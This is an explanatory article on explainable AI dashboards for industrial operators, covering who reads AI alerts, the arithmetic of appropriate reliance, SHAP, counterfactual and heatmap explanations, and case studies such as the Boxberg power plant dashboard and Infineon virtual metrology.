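# Explainable AI dashboards for industrial operators: what explanations they need and whether explanations improve decisions

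## Who uses industrial analytics, and what a good decision with AI is

Industrial analytics is software that turns plant, machine or product data into predictions, alerts, quality judgements or recommendations. Factories, mines, mills and power plants use it to detect problems early, plan repairs, sort good products from bad and save energy. Much of it now uses machine learning, in which a program learns rules from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to give users of these programs reasons for the results.

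In industry, the results usually appear on a dashboard. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, use the definition by Stephen Few, a writer on information design, who describes a dashboard as a visual display that gathers the information a person most needs for some objective on one screen, so that they can monitor it at a glance. But people also use dashboards to explore data, communicate and make decisions, and a single working definition is hard to give, according to *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). On a factory floor, a dashboard can be a wall of trend lines or one coloured tile beside a press.

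### Five uses

An ordinary plant alarm goes off when one measurement crosses a fixed limit. In anomaly detection, a model learns how measurements normally move together and flags departures from that pattern, even when each value is within its own limits. A typical example would be a pump that draws slightly too much current for the flow it delivers. The Texan company ControlRooms announced such a product in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (2026). The company says it will find anomalies across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms go off.

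Failure prediction estimates how long a particular machine will run before it breaks down. *Yantra AI* (2025) describes a prototype that shows workers live temperature and vibration curves, which machines are at risk, and how soon each is likely to break down, so that they can plan the repair.

In visual inspection, workers sort products by eye, with or without help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) studied visual inspection at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, where workers judged photographs of printed circuit boards. An AI gave each photograph a quality score from 0 (most certainly defective) to 100 (most certainly faultless). A score below 90 was a warning to the worker that a component might be missing, wrong or faulty.

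Quality prediction happens before there is a finished product to inspect. *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0* (Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, 2023) describes work with industrial partners on a model that forecasts whether a batch of material will be acceptable after a processing step. A bad forecast can be expensive because some faulty parts can be repaired, but others are scrapped at a loss. Chemical plants use a similar model, called a soft sensor, to estimate a property that no instrument can measure directly or continuously.

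Some software also recommends settings. In November 2026 the chemical company Evonik described such a system for a process that separates 1-butene, a raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained fast models on the results. A dashboard now shows plant operators how to balance energy use against product quality under current conditions, and they decide whether to adopt the recommendation. The company reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about six per cent in the first applications, which reflects the combined effect of the software and the operators.

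### The people who read the output

Control-room operators monitor the process, manage alarms, diagnose faults and take control actions (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025). They can change a setting, start a standby pump or shut a unit down, and may have only minutes to do so. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator time to carry it out. An industry guide cited in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood". Actual rates have been far higher. Investigators at Esso once counted 8,500 alarms in a twelve-hour shift, about twelve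 a minute. An AI alert adds to these alarms, and reading any explanation attached to it takes up some of the time the operator has to respond.

Field operators work among the machines, so they can listen to a bearing, read a local gauge or close a valve by hand, which nobody at a screen can do. Checking in person takes longer than reading an explanation, but it provides evidence that does not come from the model. Operators who run a single production step have less freedom to do this. Mendoza and colleagues found in talks with their partners that a machine operator has little time and needs only to spot the AI's obvious mistakes.

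Inspectors have the least time. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, or roughly ten seconds per board.

Maintenance technicians work on a longer timescale. If a failure is forecast early enough, a technician can take extra measurements, order the part and do the work during a planned stop. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, say that maintenance engineers have the expertise to judge whether such a forecast is correct. Operators and production schedulers look at the same forecast for its more immediate consequences, because they have to adjust this week's plan around the failure.

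Process engineers have even more time and can change more, including a recipe or the control scheme itself. They often deal with slow losses of quality or efficiency, and they often work with past data. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) gives the example of a dashboard that process experts use to analyse the phases of a chemical reactor's earlier batches.

Kotriwala and colleagues, most of whom work for the engineering company ABB, based their account of time pressure and expertise on their own industrial projects, and they present their conclusions as theses that still need testing. One is that machine learning in process plants is mostly used to advise people, who keep the decision and the responsibility. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a product meant to go further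 and run control rooms autonomously for the company Borouge International. In the uses described above, however, a person still has to accept or reject the software's proposals.

Most of these people are "non-expert users", an unfortunate phrase that means only that they have no training in machine learning. The Siemens workers had 13.8 years of working experience on average, and an experienced operator may know that a certain sensor reads high in wet weather, which a model can learn only if the data show it. Engineers bring theory, but an operator's knowledge depends heavily on years spent in one plant, so a new recruit can lack expertise in both machine learning and the plant.

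*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to follow AI advice, and 20 of them used novices. A novice who cannot tell a sound circuit board from a faulty one has much less to check an explanation against than an inspector does, so the results may not apply to inspectors.

### Black boxes and explanations

Black-box AI gives a score, label or alert without reasons. For example, a worker might see only that a board has a quality score of 62. A modern image model can have millions of adjustable numbers, and even its engineers cannot tell from them why a given board scored low.

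An explanation is information shown with an output to help a person understand or check it, such as a coloured patch on a photograph, a ranking of sensors or a similar past case. Adding an explanation to a finished model doesn't change the model's accuracy, so it can improve decisions only by changing what people do with the output.

### Four outcomes and one formula

On any one occasion the AI is right or wrong, and the person follows it or overrules it.

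| | Person follows | Person overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (needless overruling) |
| **AI wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision (caught error) |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. An operator may distrust a system but still follow it because there is no time to check.

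Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) traces the idea to research on operators of automated systems, many of them in industry, and argues that other fields have since stretched it too far. Measuring calibration requires checking whether the AI's output was correct. This is easy for a circuit board, which can be tested. It is harder when a technician replaces a bearing because of an AI warning, since nobody will learn whether the bearing would have failed. Recommended settings are hard to check for the same reason, since nobody can observe how the plant would have run at that time with different settings.

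Where the right answer is known, simple arithmetic shows how well the person and the AI do together. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its right outputs that the person follows, and *o* the share of its wrong outputs that the person overrules. Then

accuracy of the pair = *p*·*f* + (1 − *p*)·*o*

The first term counts right outputs that the person accepted, and the second counts wrong outputs that the person overruled. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* on the same sum. The sum assumes a yes-or-no judgement, where overruling a wrong output always produces the right answer. For a diagnosis with six possible causes, it gives only an upper limit, because a person can reject the AI's wrong cause and pick another wrong one.

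Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time and two inspectors each judge 10,000 of its outputs. One seldom overrules it, while the other is more suspicious and catches many more of its errors.

| | Seldom overrules (*f* = 0.98, *o* = 0.60) | Often overrules (*f* = 0.93, *o* = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 9,310 | 8,835 |
| Right outputs overruled | 190 | 665 |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 300 | 430 |
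| Wrong outputs followed | 200 | 70 |
| Correct decisions | 9,610 | 9,265 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 0.961 | 0.927 |

The AI alone would have made 9,500 correct decisions. The inspector who rarely overrules it makes more, despite missing 40 per cent of its errors. The suspicious inspector catches 86 per cent of the errors but makes fewer correct decisions overall than the AI alone.

When an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, its right outputs outnumber its wrong ones by nineteen to one, so overruling 1 per cent of the right outputs cancels the gain from catching 19 per cent of the wrong ones. In general, a person adds accuracy only if the errors they catch, (1 − *p*)·*o*, exceed the right outputs they spoil, *p*·(1 − *f*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *o* is the share of wrong outputs overruled and *f* is the share of right outputs followed. Needless overruling can therefore lose more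 accuracy than catching errors gains, and this happens more easily the better the AI is. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who follows less than 2*p* − 1 of all outputs must end up less accurate than the AI, whichever ones they overrule. That limit is 40 per cent for an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. People who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones should expect to lose accuracy every time they intervene.

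This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few factories would accept. Senoner and colleagues note that missing a defective product is more serious than rejecting a good one. Suppose that every AI error in the table is a faulty board it passed, and every needless overruling is a good board the inspector threw out. The suspicious inspector then stops 130 more faulty boards than the other and scraps 475 more good ones, or about 3.7 good boards for each extra fault caught. If a fault that reaches a customer costs more than 3.7 good boards, the suspicious inspector is the better choice. The ranking would not reverse in this way if the needless overrulings were faulty boards that the AI had rightly rejected and the inspector passed.

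Plain accuracy is also misleading when faults are rare. The Siemens test set had 172 good boards and 28 defective ones, so a worker who approved every board would have scored 86 per cent without catching a single defect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items passed and the share of defective items caught. It gives that worker 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The Siemens AI on its own had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent, which works out at 169 of the good boards passed and 26 of the defective ones caught.

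An explanation can raise *f*, raise *o*, or raise one while lowering the other. A persuasive explanation that accompanies every output, right or wrong, may just make people agree more often. Researchers can't tell which of these has happened by asking operators whether they feel more confident, so *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that studies measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

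There are four main views of what a dashboard should explain. The most familiar is that it should give reasons for each prediction, so that users can compare them with what they know of the plant. Another is that it should focus on explaining a process, which may be the plant's process, the analysis of its data or the user's own decision. A more recent proposal is to let users ask the system their own questions. Sceptics think that explanations improve decisions less than their designers suppose, and that a dashboard should not rely on them.

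## The case for explaining each prediction

An operator who receives an unexplained alert can judge it only by the system's past record. If the dashboard also shows the reason, the operator can compare it with what they know about the plant. If a warning of pump failure depends on a flow sensor that a technician unplugged that morning, the operator can dismiss it. If it depends on vibration and bearing temperature that have been rising together for a week, the operator has good reason to send someone to look. People who want an explanation for every prediction hope to combine the model's ability to follow hundreds of signals at once with the operator's knowledge of things that no sensor records.

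Advocates of explaining each prediction hope that experts will overrule more of the AI's wrong outputs (a higher *o* in the earlier formula) without rejecting more of its right ones (a lower *f*). This works only if wrong predictions tend to come with worse reasons than right ones and the expert can see the difference. Suppose an AI is again right 95 per cent of the time, and an expert rejects every prediction whose reason looks implausible. If 60 per cent of the wrong predictions look implausible, the expert improves accuracy when 1 per cent of the right ones do too, but reduces it when 5 per cent do.

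Explanations could also save time after a correct alert, because someone still has to find the fault. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes this argument about quality prediction in chip factories: engineers who cannot see which sensors influence a prediction find it hard to check its reliability or to connect a change in the prediction with a change in the process.

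Another argument for explanations is responsibility. In *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026), four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon said that people must answer for an AI's mistakes because nobody can hold the system accountable. Someone who has to justify shutting down a production line will want more than a score to support the decision.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

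A feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It draws on a problem in game theory: how to share a group's earnings fairly when each member's worth depends on who else has joined. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953 (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008). He later described a player's value as the amount the player is expected to add to a coalition formed at random (*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, 1967). In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the prediction is what they earn.

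Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of failure for a machine when it has no readings. With the vibration reading alone it predicts 40 per cent, with the temperature reading alone 20 per cent, and with both 60 per cent. The method divides the 50 percentage points added by the two readings between them. The amount each reading adds depends on which one comes first, so the method averages the amounts from both orders.

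| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 30 points (10 to 40) | 20 points (40 to 60) |
| Temperature first | 40 points (20 to 60) | 10 points (10 to 20) |
| Average | **35 points** | **15 points** |

A dashboard would show a baseline of 10, a bar of 35 for vibration and a bar of 15 for temperature, which add up to the prediction of 60.

With more inputs the calculation is the same, but there are more orders to average. For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

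φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input *i* is added to *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions are ½, so vibration gets ½ · 30 + ½ · 40 = 35.

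Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing a prediction has all three of the following properties. The shares and the baseline add up to the prediction. A missing input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more than before, regardless of the other inputs, that input's share cannot fall.

The shares still don't show how the readings interact. The vibration reading alone adds 30 points to the baseline, and the temperature reading alone adds 10. The other 10 of the 50 points arise only when both readings are present, and the formula gives half to each. A maintenance technician might care a great deal that the machine is both hot and shaking, but cannot see the combined effect from bars of 35 and 15.

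Most models need every input to produce a number, so a prediction "with the vibration reading alone" has to be defined. SHAP uses the average prediction over the temperatures that could accompany that vibration. This average is hard to calculate, so a common shortcut draws temperatures from past data as if they were unrelated to vibration. Because plant readings usually move together, the shortcut may run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a heavily loaded motor that stays cold.

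The number of sets is another obstacle because it doubles with every input. A process with 104 measurements has about 2 × 10³¹ sets. Practical versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample of sets or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

For a model that adds up weighted, independent inputs, the formula reduces to the input's weight multiplied by its difference from its average. If each extra millimetre per second of vibration adds 5 points of risk, and a machine vibrates at 7 where the average is 4, vibration gets 15 points. At 4 it would get none, even if it were the most important input in the model. An operator could easily misread the missing bar as a sign that the model ignores vibration, when it means only that today's vibration is average.

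### Counterfactuals and past cases

A counterfactual explanation describes how the readings would have had to differ for the prediction to change. Suppose the dashboard raises an alert when the risk of failure reaches 50 per cent, and the machine above is at 60. A search program alters the readings, runs the model on each new version, and looks for the smallest change that brings the risk below 50. The operator might then read that the dashboard would not have raised an alert if the bearing had been at 71°C instead of 78°C.

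There may be another answer in which the temperature stays the same and the vibration falls. To decide which change is smaller, the program has to compare degrees with millimetres per second. Designers often do this by measuring each change against the signal's normal variation. They also have to exclude impossible answers, such as a high flow through a closed valve.

A counterfactual explanation is attractive where the user can change something. If a model forecasts a bad batch, an engineer would like to know which setting would have produced a good forecast. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, by Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, applies the idea to interfaces for operators. But the method searches for a change to the model's inputs that would change the prediction, and that change may not improve the actual outcome. For example,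 pointing a fan at a hot bearing might clear the alert without reducing the wear.

Case-based explanations show similar past situations and what each turned out to be. The software represents each situation as a list of numbers and displays the past situations whose lists are closest to the current one. A shift worker needs no statistics to understand that a blocked filter caused the same pattern in March. The record of the blocked filter is also evidence from outside the model, which an attribution cannot provide.

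This depends on somebody having found and written down the cause. It also depends on which measurements are compared, since two events can look alike in those measurements and have different causes. A search for the closest match always returns a past event, even when the fault is new. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, reports that a dashboard for an ore-processing plant of the mining company Boliden let users see past strategies that had worked, but that the old trends overlaid on the current ones could confuse them.

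### Heatmaps

An attribution for a photograph would be a list of thousands of pixel values, so software shows it as a heatmap, with colours over the image. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, an older method called LIME makes a heatmap by hiding parts of the picture. It divides the image into patches of neighbouring pixels, replaces some of them with the average of their surroundings, and records how the output changes. After many trials, it fits a simple model that gives each patch a weight.

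A model might give a circuit board a quality score of 62 out of 100. If hiding a patch with a dark scratch raises the score to 91, that patch lowered the score by 29 points, and the heatmap colours it strongly. A patch of bare board stays uncoloured if hiding it leaves the score at 62. The choice of what to cover a patch with matters, because a model may mistake a hidden component for a missing one.

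Gradient-based methods calculate how much a neural network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, without hiding any part of the image. This is usually much faster than running hundreds of trials. A third kind of map comes from models that learn to reproduce normal images. The software subtracts the reproduction from the real image and colours the places where they differ.

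The same techniques work on sound once software has turned a recording into a picture of its frequencies over time. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares error maps with gradient-based maps. The researchers measured how well the highlighted moments overlapped with the intervals that experts had marked as abnormal, and they replaced the highlighted parts to see whether the model's output changed. Both checks are necessary because a heatmap can cover the real fault even though the model relied on something else, or it can accurately show that the model relied on an irrelevant part of the recording.

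A heatmap shows an inspector where to look, but not what should be there. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook includes an electronics inspection dashboard by the Dutch manufacturer Prodrive that shows a picture of a correct component with the heatmap. Its users found the picture very helpful.

### The Boxberg dashboard

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that combines most of these techniques. Researchers at ABB built it with the energy company LEAG for the Boxberg power plant in Germany, one of the largest in Europe. Four or five operators at a time run the plant's 900-megawatt Unit Q, in shifts of eight to twelve hours during which little may happen. When something goes wrong, they may have to look through dozens or hundreds of signals on several screens. The researchers had ten years of the unit's records, with more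 than three terabytes of sensor readings, alarms and events.

The model behind the dashboard is an autoencoder, a neural network that takes in a set of readings, usually compresses them, and tries to rebuild the originals. The researchers trained it on periods when the plant was running normally, so it learned how the signals normally vary together and rebuilds normal readings well. When the readings are abnormal, the rebuilt values stay closer to the patterns from training and so differ more from the actual readings. This difference is called the reconstruction error.

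The made-up example below uses four signals from a coal mill, which grinds coal to powder for burning, to show how much the dashboard gets from this one quantity. Each value is the signal's distance from its average, in units of its usual variation.

| Signal | Actual | Rebuilt | Error | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Pressure drop | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24% |
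| Air flow | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 12% |
| Outlet temperature | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4% |
| **Total** | | | **2.5** | **100%** |

The total error gives the anomaly score. A bar chart shows the scores for one area of the plant over time, and the operator clicks on a bar to investigate it.

The software adds up each signal's error over the period of the anomaly to get that signal's contribution. The dashboard shows the contributions as a ring chart, in which motor current would take up 60 per cent. These percentages resemble Shapley values, but they are much simpler to calculate and have none of the same guarantees. If the software squared the errors before adding them, as is common, motor current would get 83 per cent. The autoencoder rebuilds every signal from all the others, so one faulty sensor can distort the rebuilt values for healthy sensors and make them appear to contribute to the anomaly.

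When the operator selects a signal from the ring, a graph shows its actual values in blue and its "expected" values, which are the rebuilt ones, in red. For motor current, the operator would see a blue line at 1.9 and a red one at 0.4, and could tell at once that the motor was drawing more current than expected.

The errors also serve as a fingerprint for finding similar anomalies. The anomaly in the table has the fingerprint (1.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is almost the same as an earlier one with (1.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1). Another with (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.8) has the same total of 2.5, but most of it comes from the outlet temperature, so it is probably a different problem. A separate model groups past anomalies with similar fingerprints, and the dashboard colours the selected anomaly's group green. Dix and colleagues give the example of an anomaly two weeks earlier that turned out to be a clogged mill.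 If the new one resembles it, it is sensible to check for clogging first. They had tried several grouping methods but had not made a final choice.

The researchers classify the red line as a counterfactual explanation, but acknowledge that it differs from the usual kind. A strict counterfactual would be the smallest change that turned "anomaly" into "normal", which takes a search to find. Using the red line saves computing time because the autoencoder has already produced it, but the line may be far from the smallest change. If the alert limit in the example were a total error of 2.0, a modest fall in motor current might clear the alert, without going all the way from 1.9 to 0.4. The line also doesn't purely represent normal operation, since the autoencoder calculates it from the abnormal readings.

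Sensor readings alone may not show what was happening in the plant, so the dashboard also counts the alarms that went off during the anomaly and lists their descriptions. Operators found this useful because they normally have to search the control system by hand for the relevant alarms, and the dashboard shows them together. The researchers had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm.

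Two more features came from the operators' suggestions. One decodes sensor names, which follow an industry code that a young field operator may not be able to read. The other summarizes the analysis in a short paragraph. The dashboard writes this paragraph by filling in a fixed template according to rules, such as describing a score above the 75th percentile as "very high", although a language model would be the obvious tool now. The template's text is predictable, but it can only repeat what the charts already show.

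### How operators rated the dashboard

In September 2023 the researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators at LEAG's simulator and training centre, then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. Some were trainees with a few months' experience, and others had worked at the plant since it was built 40 years earlier. They rated eight parts of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

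All five gave their highest rating to the signal contributions, because these would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most gave the comparison of actual and expected trends the top mark. They currently have to look up a signal's limits in one part of the control system and compare them with readings in another. They thought similar cases would be most useful where the repair logbook recorded what the problem had been. They also agreed that the AI should only raise alerts and never act on the plant by itself.

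They worried most about two buttons for confirming or rejecting anomalies, which would provide data for retraining the model. A "chronic dissenter" who rejected everything could train the system to hide real faults. ABB nevertheless developed a mechanism that applies an operator's verdict to similar cases and filters out future false alarms, according to the EXPLAIN Project's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis* (2025), the final report of the project's German partners. This saves operators from rejecting the same false alarm repeatedly, but one mistaken rejection could hide several real faults.

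The interviews are good evidence that the dashboard meets a need, because people with long experience of the plant could name the tedious searches it would spare them. But the study did not measure decisions, so it is weak evidence that explanations improve them. A test would have given operators a mix of real and false anomalies, with and without explanations, and measured how accurately and quickly they judged them. The five participants may also have been generous because they rated the tool in front of its developers.

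The operators liked the signal contributions because they expected them to help find a fault, but there is a fault to find only if the alert is right. The researchers also intended the explanations to help operators decide whether an alert was true or false, and a high rating for fault-finding does not show that they help with that decision. Even a false alert has a signal that contributed most to it, and a field operator may waste a trip checking that signal.

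The EXPLAIN Project's final report makes a stronger claim, that understandable, interactive explanations significantly increase trust and efficiency. It describes how power plant operators tried the dashboard as a secondary system at the simulator, and how it was improved over several rounds based on their comments. This is more realistic than a demonstration, but comments are poor evidence of efficiency. The partners had a concept for installing the system in Unit Q, but the version the operators rated ran on exported data.

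### A dashboard for the people who build the models

*XAIProcessLens* (Manca, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) presents a second dashboard in which ABB researchers used counterfactuals, this time for a very different audience. It is for machine-learning engineers and data scientists in the process industries, who use it offline.

The example is a chemical reactor that makes a product in batches, each with 14 phases, such as adding ingredients, reaction, cooling and emptying. A model identifies the current phase from 20 minutes of readings of five variables, including the level in the reactor and the flow of steam into it. One part of the dashboard shows ordinary statistics, including how often the model confuses one phase with another and measures such as balanced accuracy.

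The other part offers counterfactuals at three levels of detail. The most general view shows which variables matter most across all the phases. A closer view shows which variables the model uses to tell any two phases apart. At the most detailed level, the user can generate counterfactuals for a single case, for example to see how the steam flow would have to differ for the model to classify a cooling phase as a reaction phase.

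An engineer can use such a result to improve the model. If a tiny change in steam flow changes its prediction, the model may need more training data for those phases. An operator at the reactor would have less use for the result, since they normally know which phase the batch is in. XAIProcessLens helps people find problems in the model rather than the plant problems that the Boxberg operators wanted to identify. Manca and colleagues argue that better models will eventually benefit operators too, but they left user tests to future work.

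### Explainable virtual metrology

More recent work applies explanations to virtual metrology, which estimates a product's properties from production data instead of measuring them. Virtual metrology appeals to chipmakers because measurement takes time and some tests destroy the product, so they can inspect only a sample. *Explainable Virtual Metrology in Semiconductor Industry* (Mević, 2025) describes a system developed with Infineon's data on machines that coat silicon wafers with thin layers of metal. The data cover 3,598 products and 104 process measurements, such as power, voltage, temperature and pressure. After coating, Infineon measures the layer's thickness, resistance and resistivity at 17 points on the wafer, so there are 51 values to predict.

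SHAP explains one output at a time, so an engineer would get 51 separate attributions for one wafer. Mević's method, ProjEx, produces a single explanation for all the outputs. It first selects the measurements most useful for prediction, avoiding those that duplicate each other. It then calculates how strongly each one correlates with the outputs taken together, which shows which measurements matter in general. To explain an individual wafer, it multiplies each measurement's value by that correlation.

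On a public data set with 12 outputs, ProjEx took 1.87 seconds, compared with 12.24 for SHAP and 1,267.76 for LIME. However, it selected influential inputs less consistently than SHAP across subsets of the data, with a stability score of 0.81 against 0.91.

Mević also asked 80 volunteers aged 18 to 36 how satisfied they were with the explanations. The average rating was 3.25 out of 5, and barely higher, at 3.27, among the 57 with experience of AI. As at Boxberg, the survey collected opinions and did not measure decisions. Its participants were general volunteers rather than the engineers who would use the system.

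### Reasons for a prediction and causes of a fault

An attribution describes how a model arrived at its output, not what is physically wrong. In the example of the failing machine, vibration got 35 points. A worn bearing may be causing both the vibration and the heat, and the model uses vibration as a predictor because it usually accompanies failure. Clamping the housing to stop the shaking would lower the predicted risk but leave the bearing just as worn. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook warns that attributions often rest on correlations, while operators think about how process variables affect each other.

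In Mević's study, Infineon's experts chose ten measurements for predicting the properties of the metal layer. An algorithm chose 18, only three of which the experts had also chosen. One type of model explained 90 per cent of the variation in the results with either set or with all 104 measurements. Attributions for two such models could list mostly different measurements for the same wafer, and each could describe its own model accurately. An engineer who treated either list as the cause of a thin layer might adjust the wrong setting.

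Other researchers have also been disappointed when looking for causes as a by-product of virtual metrology. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (2025), which covers tracing wafer defects across many production steps, notes that the usual approach of correlating one variable at a time with the result is known to give only weak signals.

One of the Infineon engineers whom Mević and Krivić interviewed said, "I want it to tell me where to look for the error." None of them asked for attribution scores, and Mević and Krivić conclude that SHAP scores do not locate faults or suggest where to intervene. The operators at Boxberg, however, liked the signal contributions because they showed where to look. The equipment may explain the difference. A power plant's sensors are spread over a large site, so a field operator can tell from a signal's name which mill or pump to check.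 In a coating machine, knowing that voltage contributed most narrows the search much less.

The Infineon interviews also consisted of open questions to four people who hardly used AI at work, so the fact that they did not mention attributions does not show that they would reject them. They asked for information about the process: which parameters to inspect, how the predictions had developed over time, and whether the system had data on recent maintenance or a change of recipe.

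## The case for explaining the process behind a prediction

The Infineon engineers who asked about maintenance and recipe changes were more interested in understanding the plant than the model. Many researchers agree that a dashboard should explain a process, with the prediction as one event in it, but they disagree about which process. "Process-oriented explanation" has no settled definition, and it isn't the name of a standard method for industrial dashboards. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) uses "process-oriented" for software that supports a pilot's decision from start to finish. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe how designers should develop an explanation. Other researchers want to explain how the plant is running, or how somebody analysed its data.

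To see how much these ideas differ, suppose the failing machine in the earlier example is a pump that supplies cooling water. The dashboard shows a 60 per cent risk of failure, with a bar of 35 points for vibration and another of 15 for temperature.

### The plant's process

One approach would add the operating mode, events upstream of the pump, other alarms and the next step in the work. The screen might show that operators raised the flow at 9.40, that the level in the supply tank has been falling since, and that an alarm for low inlet pressure went off at 10.05. An experienced operator would suspect cavitation, in which low inlet pressure causes bubbles to form in the water, and the bubbles shake the pump as they collapse. Refilling the tank would then make more sense than ordering a bearing. The two bars alone would fit a worn bearing as well as they fit cavitation.

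*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, argues for explaining AI in operational terms. According to the survey, feature attributions make sense to data scientists but rarely give operators anything to act on. One of its examples is a system that monitors workers for fatigue. The developers used SHAP and found that the main predictors were the angular velocity of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate. Their dashboard shows a worker's vital signs and a fatigue score, but a supervisor still has to work out what to change at the workstation.

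Production planners have a similar problem with forecasts of how long a job will take. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) proposes a system that learns these times from event logs, which are time-stamped records of steps such as pressing, bending and grinding. Planners would see each forecast with its range of uncertainty and the recorded path of work through the factory. They could also ask what would happen if they changed the plan.

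The most precise version of this idea comes from business process management, which studies work as a sequence of tasks. In *How well can large language models explain business processes*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) call it situation-aware explainability and define it as a causally sound explanation that accounts for the process context in which something occurred. They argue that ordinary XAI methods leave out the rules of the process, miss circumstances that nobody recorded in the model, and treat the order of events as cause and effect.

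They illustrate the last point with parking fines. In the log, when a car is in a dangerous place, an official submits an extended fine and then calls a tow truck. A causal analysis of the timings shows that neither task depends on the other, so the official could do both at once. Someone looking only at the order might wrongly conclude that the paperwork delayed the truck. The researchers' software gives a language model the sequence of tasks, the causal links and a feature attribution, and the model writes an explanation from them.

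Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, in *XABPs*, apply similar thinking to processes that AI runs largely by itself. They point out that a person carrying out a task needs to know what to do next and why, while a shift manager needs alerts, summaries and a way to test changes. They also ask why the software is allowed to act without a person, which attributions cannot explain. That would matter on the pump screen if the software could slow the pump by itself.

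Fahland and colleagues tested their explanations on graduate students, IBM researchers and Reddit users, and analysed 47 responses. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, which covered late pizzas, slow parking fines and delayed loan offers. For each topic, one group rated a version written with an extra kind of knowledge and another rated a version written without it. In the table below, "fidelity" combines ratings of how complete, truthful and causal an explanation seemed, and "interpretability" combines ratings of how clear, compact and comprehensible it was. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

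| Topic | Knowledge added | Fidelity, without and with | Interpretability, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Sequence of tasks | 3.86, 4.44 | 4.16, 3.98 |
| Parking fines | Causal links | 3.23, 3.71 | 3.63, 2.56 |
| Loan approval | Causal links | 3.62, 4.05 | 3.25, 3.31 |

The researchers conclude that extra knowledge makes explanations seem more faithful but harder to understand, though the evidence is thin. In a simple comparison of the groups, only the fall in interpretability for parking fines was statistically significant. Even that result is uncertain, because the paper's text and its table of groups differ on which group received the causal version. The figures above are based on the table. If the text is correct instead, causal knowledge made the explanation easier to understand.

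The researchers report significant results for every topic after controlling for participants' trust in the language model and their curiosity. But these tests assess the added knowledge, trust and curiosity together. Trust had a strong effect on its own, so the results do not show that the added knowledge had an effect. The participants also saw a correct explanation alongside the one they rated, and they had no decision to make.

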